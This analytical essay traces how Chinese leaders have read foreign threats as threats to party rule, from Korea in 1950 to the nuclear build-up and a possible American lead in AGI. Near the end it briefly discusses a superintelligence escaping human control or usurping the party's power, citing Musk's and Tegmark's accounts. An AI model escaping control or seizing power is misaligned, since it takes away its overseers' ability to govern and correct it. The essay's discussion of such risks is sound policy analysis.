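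On 1 October 1950 Stalin (1950) asked Mao for Chinese divisions, which could pass as volunteers. Mao's reply of the next day exists in two contradictory versions. In the version Beijing published, he told Stalin that China had decided to send troops. In the version that the Soviet ambassador, Nikolai Roshchin, sent to Moscow, *Ciphered Telegram from Roshchin in Beijing to Filippov* (1950), he declined for the time being. Filippov was a cover name for Stalin.

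In the Russian version, Mao gave military and domestic reasons for caution. A few poorly equipped divisions might have to retreat, and an open war between China and the United States could draw in the Soviet Union. Such a war would also ruin the plan for peaceful construction and leave many people in China dissatisfied, because they had not recovered from the last war.

Alexandre Mansourov, a scholar who worked on the Russian documents, thought the published Chinese version of Mao's message was probably unreliable, unsent or misdated, according to The Moscow Times' *Archives Show Stalin Urged Mao to Risk World War*. Historians now generally believe that Mao drafted it but did not send it. Mao expressed a similar worry in the draft, warning that a stalemate with the Americans would disrupt economic recovery and turn business owners and others against the party. At the start of October, weakness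 at home was therefore a reason to stay out of the war.

Mao's colleagues were also reluctant. When General Peng Dehuai reached the Politburo meeting of 4 October, he found a strange atmosphere and great disagreement, according to an account on the website commonprogram.science. The next day Peng argued for intervention, and the leaders agreed. On 8 October, in another message sent through Roshchin (1950), Mao told Stalin that Chinese troops might begin crossing by about the 15th.

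Then Stalin told Zhou Enlai that Soviet aircraft would not cover the Chinese troops at first, and the two apparently agreed that China should hold back. Mao accepted this on 12 October but reopened the question the next day. In *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai* (1950), he reported that the Politburo now unanimously favoured sending troops, even without Soviet air support.

Mao explained why in the same telegram. If China let the enemy reach the Yalu, the river on the border with Korea, reactionaries at home and abroad would grow more arrogant. He wrote that this would be bad for everyone, and first of all for China's north-east, where the army would be tied down and the enemy would control southern Manchuria's power supply.

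The clause about reactionaries at home is important to the argument of Chen Jian's *China's Road to the Korean War* (1994). Chen accepts that Mao wanted to protect the border but thinks border security alone cannot explain the decision. He argues that Mao also wanted to support revolution in Asia and to use the crisis to keep the Chinese revolution going at home. These motives involve ambition as much as fear. Expecting American success to encourage his enemies would be a sign of insecurity, but Mao may have been quite confident if he saw the crisis as a chance to mobilise his people.

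The argument that China intervened in Korea to secure its border rests partly on what Zhou told officials on 24 October, after Chinese troops had entered the country. He asked how many soldiers China would need to guard a thousand *li* of river (about 500 kilometres), year after year, without knowing when the enemy might come. He said nobody could concentrate on economic construction under that threat. Thomas Christensen, whose book on the 1958 crisis also covers Korea, finds this fear of a permanent American presence a more convincing explanation for the intervention than a wish to mobilise the public.

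The foreign-threat and regime-insecurity explanations of China's entry into the Korean War overlap. Allen Whiting's *China Crosses the Yalu* (1960), the classic account of China as a state responding to a foreign threat, gives little weight to the power stations on the Yalu. Whiting thought Chinese leaders were worried that a powerful enemy next door could exploit weaknesses inside China. Mao had also told the Politburo in early August 1950, well before the Inchon landing, that an American victory would make Washington arrogant and a threat to China. He was therefore worried about more than an army on the Yalu.

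Still, Mao named the north-east first in his telegram and gave several practical reasons concerning it, but included only one phrase about reactionaries at home. Fear for the party's rule probably strengthened a decision he had good reason to make anyway. Nothing in these messages suggests that he would have gone to war to impress opponents in China if there had been no foreign army in North Korea.

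The party also acted directly against those opponents. On 10 October, while the party was still deciding whether to intervene, the Central Committee ordered a harsher campaign against "counter-revolutionaries", including former Nationalist officials and members of secret societies. By the party's later count, the campaign killed about 712,000 people. At the end of December the government also began taking over American-funded schools, hospitals and churches, the forms of American influence that Mao had described to Stalin a year earlier.

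Liu Shaoqi remarked in 1951 that the noise of the Korean War made land reform and the campaign of repression easier to carry out. His remark shows that the leaders saw that the war helped them at home, but China had already been fighting for months when he made it.

### Peaceful evolution after 1989

In the 1950s the party began using the term "peaceful evolution" for a Western strategy of ending communist rule without war. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, said publicly that he hoped communist societies would change from within. According to the memoirs of Bo Yibo, a senior economic official, Mao had three of Dulles's speeches translated and discussed them with colleagues in Hangzhou in November 1959. Mao concluded that Washington hoped to corrupt the party rather than fight it, and in the 1960s he made this danger a theme of his campaigns.

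After the army cleared the protesters from Beijing in June 1989, Deng Xiaoping blamed the unrest partly on foreign influence. On 9 June he told army commanders that the storm had been bound to come, because of the international climate and conditions inside China. In October he told former American president Richard Nixon that the United States had been too deeply involved in the unrest. In November he told former Tanzanian president Julius Nyerere that Western countries were waging a world war without gunsmoke to turn socialist countries capitalist.

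Deng had reasons to exaggerate foreign responsibility for the protests. He wanted Washington to lift its sanctions, and casting China as the injured party helped. Blaming foreigners also diverted attention from the inflation and corruption that had brought many of the protesters onto the streets. In Garver's account, Mao had similarly blamed India for the Tibetan revolt. But Deng gave his 9 June speech to Chinese officers, and he also mentioned domestic causes in it. He probably did believe that the West hoped the party would fall, since many Western politicians were openly saying so.

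The sanctions were limited. The United States stopped arms sales and suspended high-level contacts, and Western governments held up new World Bank loans. But within weeks, President George H. W. Bush secretly sent his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, to Beijing. Deng told Scowcroft that China would not let anyone interfere in its internal affairs.

In September 1989 Deng called for calm in foreign affairs and advised his colleagues to hold their ground and deal with problems one at a time. Over the next few years he added that China should keep a low profile and never seek to lead the socialist countries. The border settlements of the early 1990s and several concessions to the United States fitted this advice. In 1990 China lifted martial law in Beijing, released hundreds of detainees and let the dissident physicist Fang Lizhi leave the American embassy, where he had taken refuge.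 It also abstained when the United Nations Security Council authorised force against Iraq. These steps helped Bush defend China's trade privileges in Congress.

The party gave up none of its own power. It investigated members who had supported the 1989 protests and sent new students at Peking University to a year of military training. It strengthened the paramilitary police so that it would not need to send the army into the capital again. It abandoned deposed party leader Zhao Ziyang's plan to separate party bodies from the government. From the early 1990s, schools taught more about China's humiliation by foreign powers, which gave young people a reason to distrust the countries that many protesters had admired.

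The leaders agreed about the danger but disagreed about how to respond. Some veterans argued that foreign investment and private business would themselves bring peaceful evolution to China. If they had won, fear of the West would have led to a more closed economy. But on his tour of southern China in early 1992, Deng said that the party would not have survived June 1989 without the economic gains from reform, and he called "leftism" a greater danger than the right. The party congress that autumn endorsed faster reform.

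Chinese leaders who read American intentions the same way could still favor quite different policies, and the outcome depended on who won the argument in Beijing. Even without Deng, China might have shown restraint because it needed foreign markets or because it had no way to threaten the United States into changing its attitude.

### Colour revolutions

Between 2003 and 2005, popular uprisings removed the governments of Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. Kyrgyzstan's ousted president, Askar Akayev, had been China's partner in the border settlement. Western governments and foundations had supported some of the opposition groups and election monitors. Chinese officials called these uprisings "colour revolutions" and saw them as a faster form of peaceful evolution. Beijing responded by investigating foreign-funded organisations in China, and a law that took effect in 2017 put foreign non-governmental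 organisations under police supervision.

The party saw the same danger in the Hong Kong protests of 2019, this time on Chinese territory. In August Zhang Xiaoming, head of the government office responsible for Hong Kong, said that the protests had clear features of a colour revolution. State media published accusations against an American diplomat who had met activists. The party moved paramilitary police to the mainland side of the boundary but did not send them in. In June 2020 it imposed a national security law on the city that made subversion and collusion with foreign forces crimes.

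Beijing was in a tariff dispute with Washington throughout these months, yet it signed a trade agreement in January 2020, between the protests and the new law. As in 1990, it blamed the United States for unrest, punished people within its reach and kept negotiating with the Americans over trade.

### The internet

The party worried about the internet before Xi Jinping took power. It blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009, the year of the riots in Ürümqi. In January 2010 Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, made internet freedom part of American foreign policy. After the Arab uprisings of early 2011, anonymous online messages called for a "jasmine revolution" in China, and the police detained dozens of activists.

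The party's censorship showed that it worried most about protest. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected millions of Chinese social media posts before the censors could remove them, and published the results in 2013. They found that the censors concentrated on posts that might bring people together in the streets, including some that supported the government. Posts criticising the government were not much more likely to be removed than others.

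In April 2013 the Central Committee's General Office sent officials an internal warning known as Document No. 9. It listed seven ideas as dangerous, including constitutional democracy, universal values, civil society and Western notions of a free press. The General Office accused "Western anti-China forces" and dissidents inside the country of targeting the party's leadership and trying to infiltrate its ideological work, and it told officials to clean up opinion online. In 2015 a court sentenced the journalist Gao Yu to seven years in prison for leaking the document.

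On 19 August 2013 Xi told a national meeting of propaganda officials that the internet was now the main battlefield for public opinion. He said that Western forces hoped to use it to bring China down, and that whether the party could hold that battlefield would directly affect the country's ideological and regime security. This is among the clearest evidence for any of these episodes, because Xi connected a technology that American companies dominated with the survival of party rule.

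In June 2013, between the document and the speech, Edward Snowden, a former contractor of the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency obtained data from American internet companies and had hacked targets in China. The following March, newspapers reported that the NSA had also broken into the servers of Huawei, China's largest telecommunications company.

Snowden's disclosures concerned a threat to the state, such as an American agency reading Chinese officials' email, whereas Document No. 9 concerned threats to the party, such as a website spreading calls for elections. Document No. 9 came first, so the party already feared for its rule before the disclosures. The disclosures proved that China's networks were open to a foreign government, which strengthened those who wanted Chinese equipment in them.

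Xi dealt with both dangers together. In February 2014 he took charge of a new leading group for cybersecurity and the internet, which oversaw both censorship and network security. That May the government excluded Windows 8 from its new computers. In a speech in April 2016, Xi said that China's greatest hidden danger was its dependence on other countries for core technology. The Cybersecurity Law, in force from June 2017, required operators of critical systems to keep important data in China and required network companies to help the police.

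Censorship came first and worked quickly. In the late summer of 2013 the police detained several popular commentators, and the courts ruled that a false and defamatory post could bring a prison sentence if other users shared it 500 times. Replacing foreign technology took far longer. In 2022 the government reportedly told state companies to switch to Chinese software by 2027, a deadline fourteen years after Snowden's disclosures.

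In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking to help its companies. China did not offer to discuss censorship. It let Apple and Microsoft stay if they accepted its rules, which preserved much of the economic benefit of American technology while reducing the political risk. Chinese leaders could do this because they could filter the internet at the border. This approach would be harder to use against a technology that threatened the party from outside China, regardless of what Chinese people could see or use.

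### The nuclear build-up

For decades China kept a small nuclear force meant to survive an attack and strike back. As late as 2020 it had about 220 weapons, 5 to 6 per cent of the American or Russian stockpile, according to *China’s misunderstood nuclear expansion* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023). That year it began building three fields of silos for more than 300 intercontinental missiles. The US Defense Department expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

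Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who used to work in Beijing, thinks China's nuclear policy is changing mainly for political reasons. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, Zhao (2024) explains that Chinese leaders and Western experts use the term "strategic stability" differently. Western experts mean a situation in which neither side gains by striking first or building more weapons. Chinese leaders mean a stable overall relationship, which above all requires Washington to accept the legitimacy of China's political system.

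Zhao gives four reasons why new American weapons cannot explain the build-up. American improvements were mostly gradual, and China did not greatly expand its forces after Ronald Reagan announced a missile defence programme in 1983 or George W. Bush left the treaty limiting such defences in 2002. Silos are a more expensive way to overcome missile defences than missiles that manoeuvre or carry decoys. Many Chinese nuclear experts did not see the expansion coming and still cannot explain its military purpose. And when foreign researchers found the silos, Chinese state media called them windmills, although a government responding to an American threat could have openly blamed Washington.

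Zhao describes two stages in the build-up. Xi took office in 2012 expecting the United States to resist China's rise. That December he told the missile force to become "powerful", a word his predecessors had rarely used for it. According to a professor at the force's college, Xi listed the roles of nuclear weapons as political, diplomatic and then military. He praised Russia for investing in its arsenal while its economy declined. He made the missile force a full service of the armed forces in 2015 and told it in 2016 to move faster. At this stage Xi seems to have been preparing for trouble and seeking status, and Zhao does not claim that he thought the party was in immediate danger.

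The second stage followed the collapse in relations with Washington. American officials condemned repression in Xinjiang and Hong Kong and restricted technology exports, and Chinese leaders increasingly suspected them of seeking regime change. In 2020 the Ministry of State Security reportedly warned that China faced its most hostile international environment since 1989 and should prepare for armed conflict in the worst case. That autumn the Central Committee called for a "high-level strategic deterrent". In March 2021 Xi told military delegates to "accelerate" its construction, a word the published plan did not use. In Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (2026), Zhao links this order to the first Trump administration's attacks on China's political system during the pandemic.

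Nuclear weapons cannot stop domestic protests, so they can affect party rule only by influencing American policy. Zhao finds Chinese experts arguing that a larger arsenal would make Washington more respectful and less inclined to encourage instability in China. In a Chinese military textbook, the tasks of strategic weapons also include creating a good internal and external environment. But most of Zhao's quotations from Xi concern national strength, status and foreign pressure, and the link to the party's survival is mainly Zhao's inference.

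In *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023) explain the same build-up without regime insecurity, although Fravel made that idea central to the study of China's borders. In a security dilemma, steps that one country takes to protect itself look threatening to another, which then responds. They call this one "entangled" because conventional and nuclear weapons affect each other.

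They base this on Chinese writing about strategy, and find little evidence that China has adopted a new nuclear strategy. As the conventional balance in East Asia shifts and the United States develops smaller nuclear weapons, Chinese strategists increasingly fear that the United States would use a few of these weapons in a war. They also believe that American non-nuclear weapons could threaten China's nuclear forces. China is therefore making sure that enough of those forces would survive to retaliate, partly by preparing to attack American missile defences with cyber weapons, electronic warfare and anti-satellite weapons.

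Zhao's point about silos is weaker against this argument than against the usual one about missile defence. Fravel and his co-authors say that China fears a disarming first strike, among other things, and Zhao concedes that large numbers of silos may be particularly useful in preventing one. Fravel and his co-authors also warn against inferring a government's motives from the weapons it builds, which Zhao does to some extent.

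Zhao's third point weakens their case more. He reports that Chinese experts were surprised. If Xi decided with a few officers and did not consult the experts, their published debates may be weak evidence of his reasons. But Zhao learned of the experts' continuing confusion in private conversations, which other researchers cannot check.

The timing fits poorly with the idea that fear of regime change caused the expansion. China began the silo fields in 2020, before Xi's order to accelerate, and must have planned them earlier still. Zhao himself thinks Xi's 2016 visit to the missile force was probably a key moment in the decision. So the hostility of 2020 at most enlarged or sped up a programme already under way.

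Zhao's explanation is also hard to disprove, because under it both pressure and restraint from Washington would lead Beijing to build more weapons. He writes in his 2026 essay that Washington has become more cautious about Taiwan and more interested in a stable relationship since Trump returned to office. If Beijing built weapons because it feared American hostility, one might expect it to slow down, but in mid-March 2026 it promised to "strengthen and enlarge" its strategic deterrent. Zhao may be right that Beijing takes the milder American behaviour as proof that the build-up works.

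A reasonable compromise is that fear of a disarming strike largely explains the kind of nuclear force China is building, while Xi's political aims help explain its size and the speed of the buildup. In *What Are China's Nuclear Weapons For?*, a reply to the analyst Ashley Tellis published by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, however, Zhao doubts that Beijing has thought its nuclear goals through. He blames a closed system in which loyalty often counts for more than technical judgement.

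American interventions in Venezuela and Iran in 2026 gave Beijing new evidence of what Washington does to governments it dislikes. Beijing responded, as before, by preparing for a more dangerous United States while leaving room for a bargain. Zhao (2026), in *The U.S. Venezuela Operation Will Harden China's Security Calculation*, reports that Chinese strategists thought the United States had dared to act because Venezuela was so much weaker. They did not see a greater risk of an attack on China, but they concluded that it needed more military power. Officially, Beijing reacted with restraint, perhaps hoping to trade some influence in Latin America for American concessions on Taiwan and technology.

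### How Xi's security doctrine joins party and state

On 15 April 2014 Xi presented the "overall national security outlook" to the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a party body that he chairs. The commission deals with domestic and foreign threats together. Xi listed eleven kinds of security, from political and military to ecological and nuclear. He called the people's security the purpose of national security, political security its foundation and economic security its base.

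The National Security Law of July 2015 gave the idea legal form. Article 2 defines national security as the relative absence of danger to a list of things, starting with *guojia zhengquan*, which translators have rendered as "state power", "political power" or "the regime". Sovereignty, unity and territory come after it. Xi had also used the word *zhengquan* in August 2013, when he said that the internet affected the security of the regime. Because the word covers both the country's government and the party's hold on it, the law can protect both.

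The party has since made the order of its priorities clearer. In December 2020 Xi told the Politburo to put political security first and to protect the regime and the political system. His report to the October 2022 party congress was the first to give national security its own chapter.

In May 2025 the government published its first white paper on national security, which called the people's security the "ultimate goal" and political security the "fundamental task" (China Daily, 2025). The Chinese government (2025) also said it opposed overstretching the concept of national security, presumably with American export controls in mind. Yet its own doctrine now covers around twenty fields, including outer space, the deep sea and artificial intelligence. The preface linked security to the "stability and longevity" of Chinese modernisation, as translated in the Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper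 Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History*.

The connection predates Xi. In July 2009, under his predecessor, the senior diplomat Dai Bingguo told American officials that China's first core interest was to preserve its basic system and state security, with sovereignty and territory second. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government listed support for the party's leadership and the socialist system ahead of the defence of Chinese territory among the army's missions. Xi applied this order of priorities to almost every field of policy and created an institution to enforce it.

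The doctrine makes it harder to tell from official language whether leaders fear for the party or the country. In October 1950 Mao could mention reactionaries at home and Manchuria's power supply as separate concerns, which historians can weigh against each other. An official today can call both national security. He must also treat political security as the foundation of other kinds of security, so he will probably mention the party whether or not he thinks it is in danger. If officials use such language more often, that is therefore weak evidence that leaders are more afraid.

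The government's actions are often a better guide than its words to whether it fears for its rule. When it reacts to something abroad by controlling what Chinese people can read, whom they can meet or who may fund them, it is probably worried about its rule. Moving submarines and missiles suggests a more ordinary military fear. This test fails for measures that address both fears, such as making chips and operating systems in China, and if Zhao is right, it fails for nuclear weapons too.

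The doctrine also affects what leaders hear, because it makes officials more likely to overstate a threat to the party than to overlook one. An official who describes a foreign development as a threat to political security puts it in the party's most important category, and colleagues who say he is exaggerating take a risk. Zhao thinks the purge of the missile force has made generals less willing to support unpopular ideas such as arms control, for fear of seeming disloyal.

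Another government can reassure Beijing only to a limited extent by saying that its quarrel is with the party and not with China. In July 2020 US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that the Chinese people were completely distinct from the Communist Party and called on free countries to empower them. Xi answered that September, in a speech marking the 75th anniversary of Japan's defeat, that the Chinese people would never let anyone separate them from the party. In its account of Xi's meeting with Joe Biden in Bali in November 2022, Beijing chose to include Biden's assurance that the United States did not seek to change China's system.

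## Would Beijing read a US lead in AGI as a threat to party rule?

Beijing probably would, though it would fear for more than the party. Chinese officials already describe hostile uses of AI, mostly propaganda and hacking, as a danger to the party's rule. Their best-known texts do not suggest that Washington would use AGI to remove the party, but several Americans have written things that a suspicious reader in Beijing could take as a plan to do so.

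### Seven ways to read an American lead

An American lead in AGI could worry Chinese leaders for different reasons, some of which have little to do with who governs China. It might also not worry them much.

| Reading | What leaders would fear | What would show that they hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Military inferiority | Losing a war, or losing the ability to retaliate | Military plans and budgets that change because of AGI |
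| Economic dependence | Having to buy American technology on American terms | Effort concentrated on chips, and complaints about export controls |
| Intrusion | American AI breaking into the systems that the party uses to watch people and command the army | Urgent work on police, party and army networks |
| Persuasion and subversion | Foreign AI turning Chinese people against the party | New censorship, and limits on contact with foreign AI |
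| Removal | Washington using its lead to bring the party down | Internal documents that call this the purpose of the lead |
| AGI as a rival power | Losing control to a machine, whoever built it | Limits on China's own most advanced models |
| No special threat | Little more than with earlier technologies | A policy of adopting ordinary AI, and calm after American breakthroughs |

Losing a war or depending on American chips would hurt any Chinese government, while subversion and removal from power threaten the party in particular. A cyber intrusion could threaten the state or the party, depending on what the intruder wanted. Stealing a submarine design would harm the state, but copying or corrupting police records could weaken the party's hold on its opponents. Hackers may not need advanced AI for that. In 2022, a hacker offered to sell what he claimed were Shanghai police records on a billion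 people.

Leaders could easily hold four or five of these views at once, but the differences still matter to other governments. An American promise to stay out of Chinese politics might reassure a leader who fears removal from power, but it would not reassure a general who expects to lose his missiles.

Chinese texts on AI vary widely in authority. Officials take direction from Xi's speeches, the Politburo's study sessions and the laws. A minister writing in an official magazine is nearly as authoritative, though he also has an interest in promoting his ministry. Editors at the army's newspaper check essays against the party line, so the party at least tolerates the arguments they print. Scholars and company founders have more freedom, so their views are a poorer guide to what the leaders think.

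### What Xi has told the party

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018, according to the translators' note to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session* (2025). Xi said that China had to rely on itself, focus on practical uses and develop AI in a "beneficial, safe, and fair" way. He also said that AI posed unprecedented risks, and called for systems to monitor it and respond to emergencies. He did not mention AGI, as the China researcher Kyle Chan pointed out in *Does China Care About AGI?* (2026).

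Commentators then repeated the message. Li's *Building an Artificial Intelligence Governance System with Chinese Characteristics*, an essay for a Marxist research website, quotes Xi's call to "face up to gaps, redouble efforts". The quotation shows that Xi admits China is behind, though the essay is not independent evidence of what leaders think.

Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025) summarises another session that Xi chaired, in November 2025, on controlling online opinion. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology conclude that the party still worries about its control of online discussion, but they think Xi sees AI more as a tool for keeping that control than as a threat to it. The party owns or supervises every large platform in China, so its censors can use AI there on a scale that foreign propagandists could not match.

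*Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that two months later Xi told officials that AI was as transformative as the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and that China must not let it "spiral out of control". He may have meant that people could use AI to organise outside the party's control, or that AI could stop obeying anyone.

In July Xi addressed the world on AI at a conference in Shanghai, where he warned against "new historical injustices". In *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, Ma (2026) treats his appearance as a sign that Beijing now counts AI as a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. Xi also objected in the speech to stretching the idea of national security, a complaint Beijing usually aims at American export controls.

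In public, Xi talks about AI mainly as something China must be good at and must not depend on other countries for. That fits a worry about economic dependence better than fear for the party. But it can't settle what he says in private, because a leader who thought American AI might bring him down would be unlikely to say so publicly. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that Beijing hides both its strengths and its weaknesses to avoid a clash before it is ready. If so, the public record understates whatever alarm there is.

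### Chatbots and "core socialist values"

The party first responded to generative AI by controlling what it could tell Chinese people. Rules on the technology took effect in August 2023, nine months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. They require services to uphold "core socialist values", the party's official list of twelve virtues, and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system. A company whose chatbot could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment, which reflects the same worry about mobilisation that guides social media censors.

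A 2024 technical standard requires companies to test their models on questions that a chatbot should refuse, and the models must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. Companies must also test the models on questions that a chatbot should answer, and the models may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. Regulators wanted chatbots to be useful as well as obedient.

The 2023 rules exempt research and any system that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a laboratory could train an extremely capable model without falling under them. The regulators were concerned with what the public would read, not with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

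The history of these rules also gives a little evidence of how the party behaves when it is behind. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington research organisation, divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods. The government encouraged companies until early 2020, cracked down on them until late 2022, and then loosened its grip until early 2025 to help them catch up and to revive growth. Since then, the direction of policy has been unsettled. ChatGPT appeared just as the crackdown ended, and the final rules were milder than the draft the regulator had published in April 2023. The party therefore kept its political red lines but otherwise relaxed its rules after an American company took a clear lead in a technology that could discuss Tiananmen. The bad economy was part of the reason, and a chatbot is much less frightening than AGI, but leaders who thought the American lead endangered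 their rule would have had little reason to loosen anything.

The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, brings party rule and AI together. Article 3 includes the party's leadership and Xi's security doctrine. Article 20 supports AI research, the chips and data centres AI runs on, and closer monitoring of risks.

### The spy chief's warning

The most explicit official text is an article on AI that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published on 13 September 2026 in the magazine of China's internet regulator. Chen worked under Xi in Zhejiang province, and his ministry handles both foreign espionage and domestic counterintelligence. He wrote that adversaries who abuse AI could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security", according to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability*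 (2026).

Chen warned that "hostile forces" could use faked images, machine-written text and networks of automated accounts to spread political rumours and turn Chinese people against one another. He said foreign intelligence agencies could use AI to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information, and countries with a lead in AI could cite national security to restrict technology, monopolise standards and keep their systems closed. The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security*, an AFP report, adds that he named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and a cybersecurity version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He also thought the war between the United States and Iran had shown the value of better AI on the battlefield.

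Chen's article touched on subversion, intrusion, military inferiority and economic dependence. According to AFP, he did not discuss existential risks, which would include AI that escapes human control. He does not accuse Washington of planning to bring down the party with AI in either report, although "hostile forces" is the party's usual phrase for people it suspects of wanting to overthrow it.

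Officials now mention political security as a matter of course, so Chen's use of the phrase is weak evidence of what the party fears. The space he gives the subject is better evidence. Bloomberg puts "public-opinion wars" at the top of the concerns he describes, and Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, which introduces a French translation of the article, concludes that the party worries above all about its control of the political process. But Chen's job is to stop subversion, and a minister of industry would presumably have started with chips, so Chen's emphasis may not reflect the whole party's.

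A bigger difficulty is that the propaganda threat Chen fears would exist even if the US and China were level in AI. Anyone can run fake accounts with a free, year-old model, including one made in China.

A US lead does matter in hacking. Anthropic's Mythos model can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without much human help. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026, and within a month the makers of the Firefox browser had fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. The company argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the party could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. Chinese officials can make the same argument about an American lead. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who complained that China was still sharpening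 its swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". The company was campaigning for tighter export controls and had reason to choose a vivid quotation, but Chen named the same model, which suggests that the alarm reached the top of the security ministry.

### An army essay on AGI

In January 2025, well before Mythos, the army's newspaper printed *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025). Rong and Hu write as teachers at the National Defense University, which trains the army's most senior commanders. Hu Xiaofeng, who held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the army's first large computer wargaming system, and Xi personally signed the order for one of his decorations. Rong and Hu spell out the Chinese term once and then use the English letters "AGI", so they plainly mean a human-level system and not just a versatile product.

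Rong and Hu reject the view that AI merely improves existing weapons, arguing that AGI would speed up science itself and give autonomous weapons the advantage in attack. They then turn to the historian Geoffrey Blainey's theory, on which Pottinger and Turpin also rely, that wars begin when governments misjudge each other's strength. They doubt that AGI would prevent wars by giving each side better estimates. Accurate predictions, they argue, could make leaders overconfident and tempt them into desperate gambles, and if AGI favours the attacker, the best defence is to strike first.

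Rong and Hu raise a dilemma about deterrence that they do not resolve. An AGI that needs human permission to fire frightens an enemy less, but one that can fire without it puts human lives in the hands of a machine. They cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he has never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one, and ask whether people could control AGI at all. They end by telling readers to learn how to guard against an adversary's "AGI surprise strike".

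Rong and Hu's essay is about war and does not mention the party's hold on power. They come closest in a passage on language, where they warn that an AGI could shape public opinion before a conflict starts and weaken a nation's will to fight. That concern could easily extend to subversion in peacetime, but they discuss it only in relation to war.

The essay filled a page of the newspaper's forum section, but its English translator found no follow-up. Army writers in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical questions, such as how to use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The essay shows that people close to China's senior commanders were thinking hard about AGI by early 2025, but it is unclear whether the commanders themselves were.

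### Does Beijing take AGI seriously?

Western researchers disagree about this, partly because the Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either artificial general intelligence or simply general-purpose AI, which can do varied tasks such as writing a letter and summarising a contract. In October 2025 Matthew Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, argued that AGI had quietly become central to Beijing's strategy. The translator of the army essay objects that most of Johnson's evidence fits general-purpose AI better.

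Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, found little sign of a top-down AGI effort, though he acknowledged he could not see into China's defence sector. The government's "AI+" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading the technology, with targets of 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of comments on the April 2025 session, likewise thinks Beijing chose to widen access to computing power and data instead of backing "handpicked AGI champions".

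Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a security conference in January 2026 that competition in AI is a marathon with a blurred finishing line, and that the winner will be the country that spreads AI most efficiently, not the one that makes a breakthrough (Ma 2026, *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*, Global Times). If he is right, an American lead in AGI is no emergency for China. His view is also convenient for a country short of computing power. A senior Alibaba researcher said the same month that American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Chan told a congressional committee in April that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion over three years. He thought the United States would hold "the decisive advantage" if everything depended on computing power and a race to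 AGI, but he evidently doubts that it does.

Helen Toner of the Georgetown centre disagrees. She told NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* that it is wrong to think China cares only about applications, because some researchers and parts of the government have long been interested in AGI. DeepSeek's founder has called AGI his company's destination, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive presented a roadmap to superintelligence. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, takes a middle position in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley.

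Most of this debate is about whether China is trying to build AGI, although a government that neglects AGI at home could still fear another country's. Leaders who doubt that AGI is close, however, probably won't worry much about an American one. If they turn out to be wrong, they could become frightened quickly and have less time to think than if they had expected AGI all along.

### Could the party fear the machine itself?

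Elon Musk believes he instilled this fear in Chinese leaders. After spending three days in China at the end of May 2023, he told two members of Congress that July that he had warned senior leaders there that a digital superintelligence could usurp the party's power. He thought the point had "resonated", the South China Morning Post reported. Edgerton, who covered the same conversation for Bloomberg, reported that Musk admitted to "some vested interests in China", where Tesla has a factory. One of the two members, the Republican Mike Gallagher, doubted that Beijing had ever played a constructive role in global institutions.

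Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for a halt to AGI development, gave a more dramatic version. He told CNBC (2024) that, by Musk's account, the officials reacted very strongly, that some of them had never considered the danger, and that China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later.

Tegmark was repeating what Musk had told him about a meeting that no other participant has described, and CNBC got no comment from China's foreign ministry. The dates also don't fit the claim that Musk's warning led to China's rules on generative AI. The regulator published its draft on 11 April, weeks before Musk arrived, and issued the final text six weeks after he left. China already had rules in force on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The generative AI rules also don't cover unreleased models, so they would be an odd response to a warning about superintelligence. At most, the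 story suggests that some officials listened to Musk.

A few years earlier, when most experts thought superintelligence was decades away, the South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* had already suggested that winning the race to build it might be a disaster for the party.

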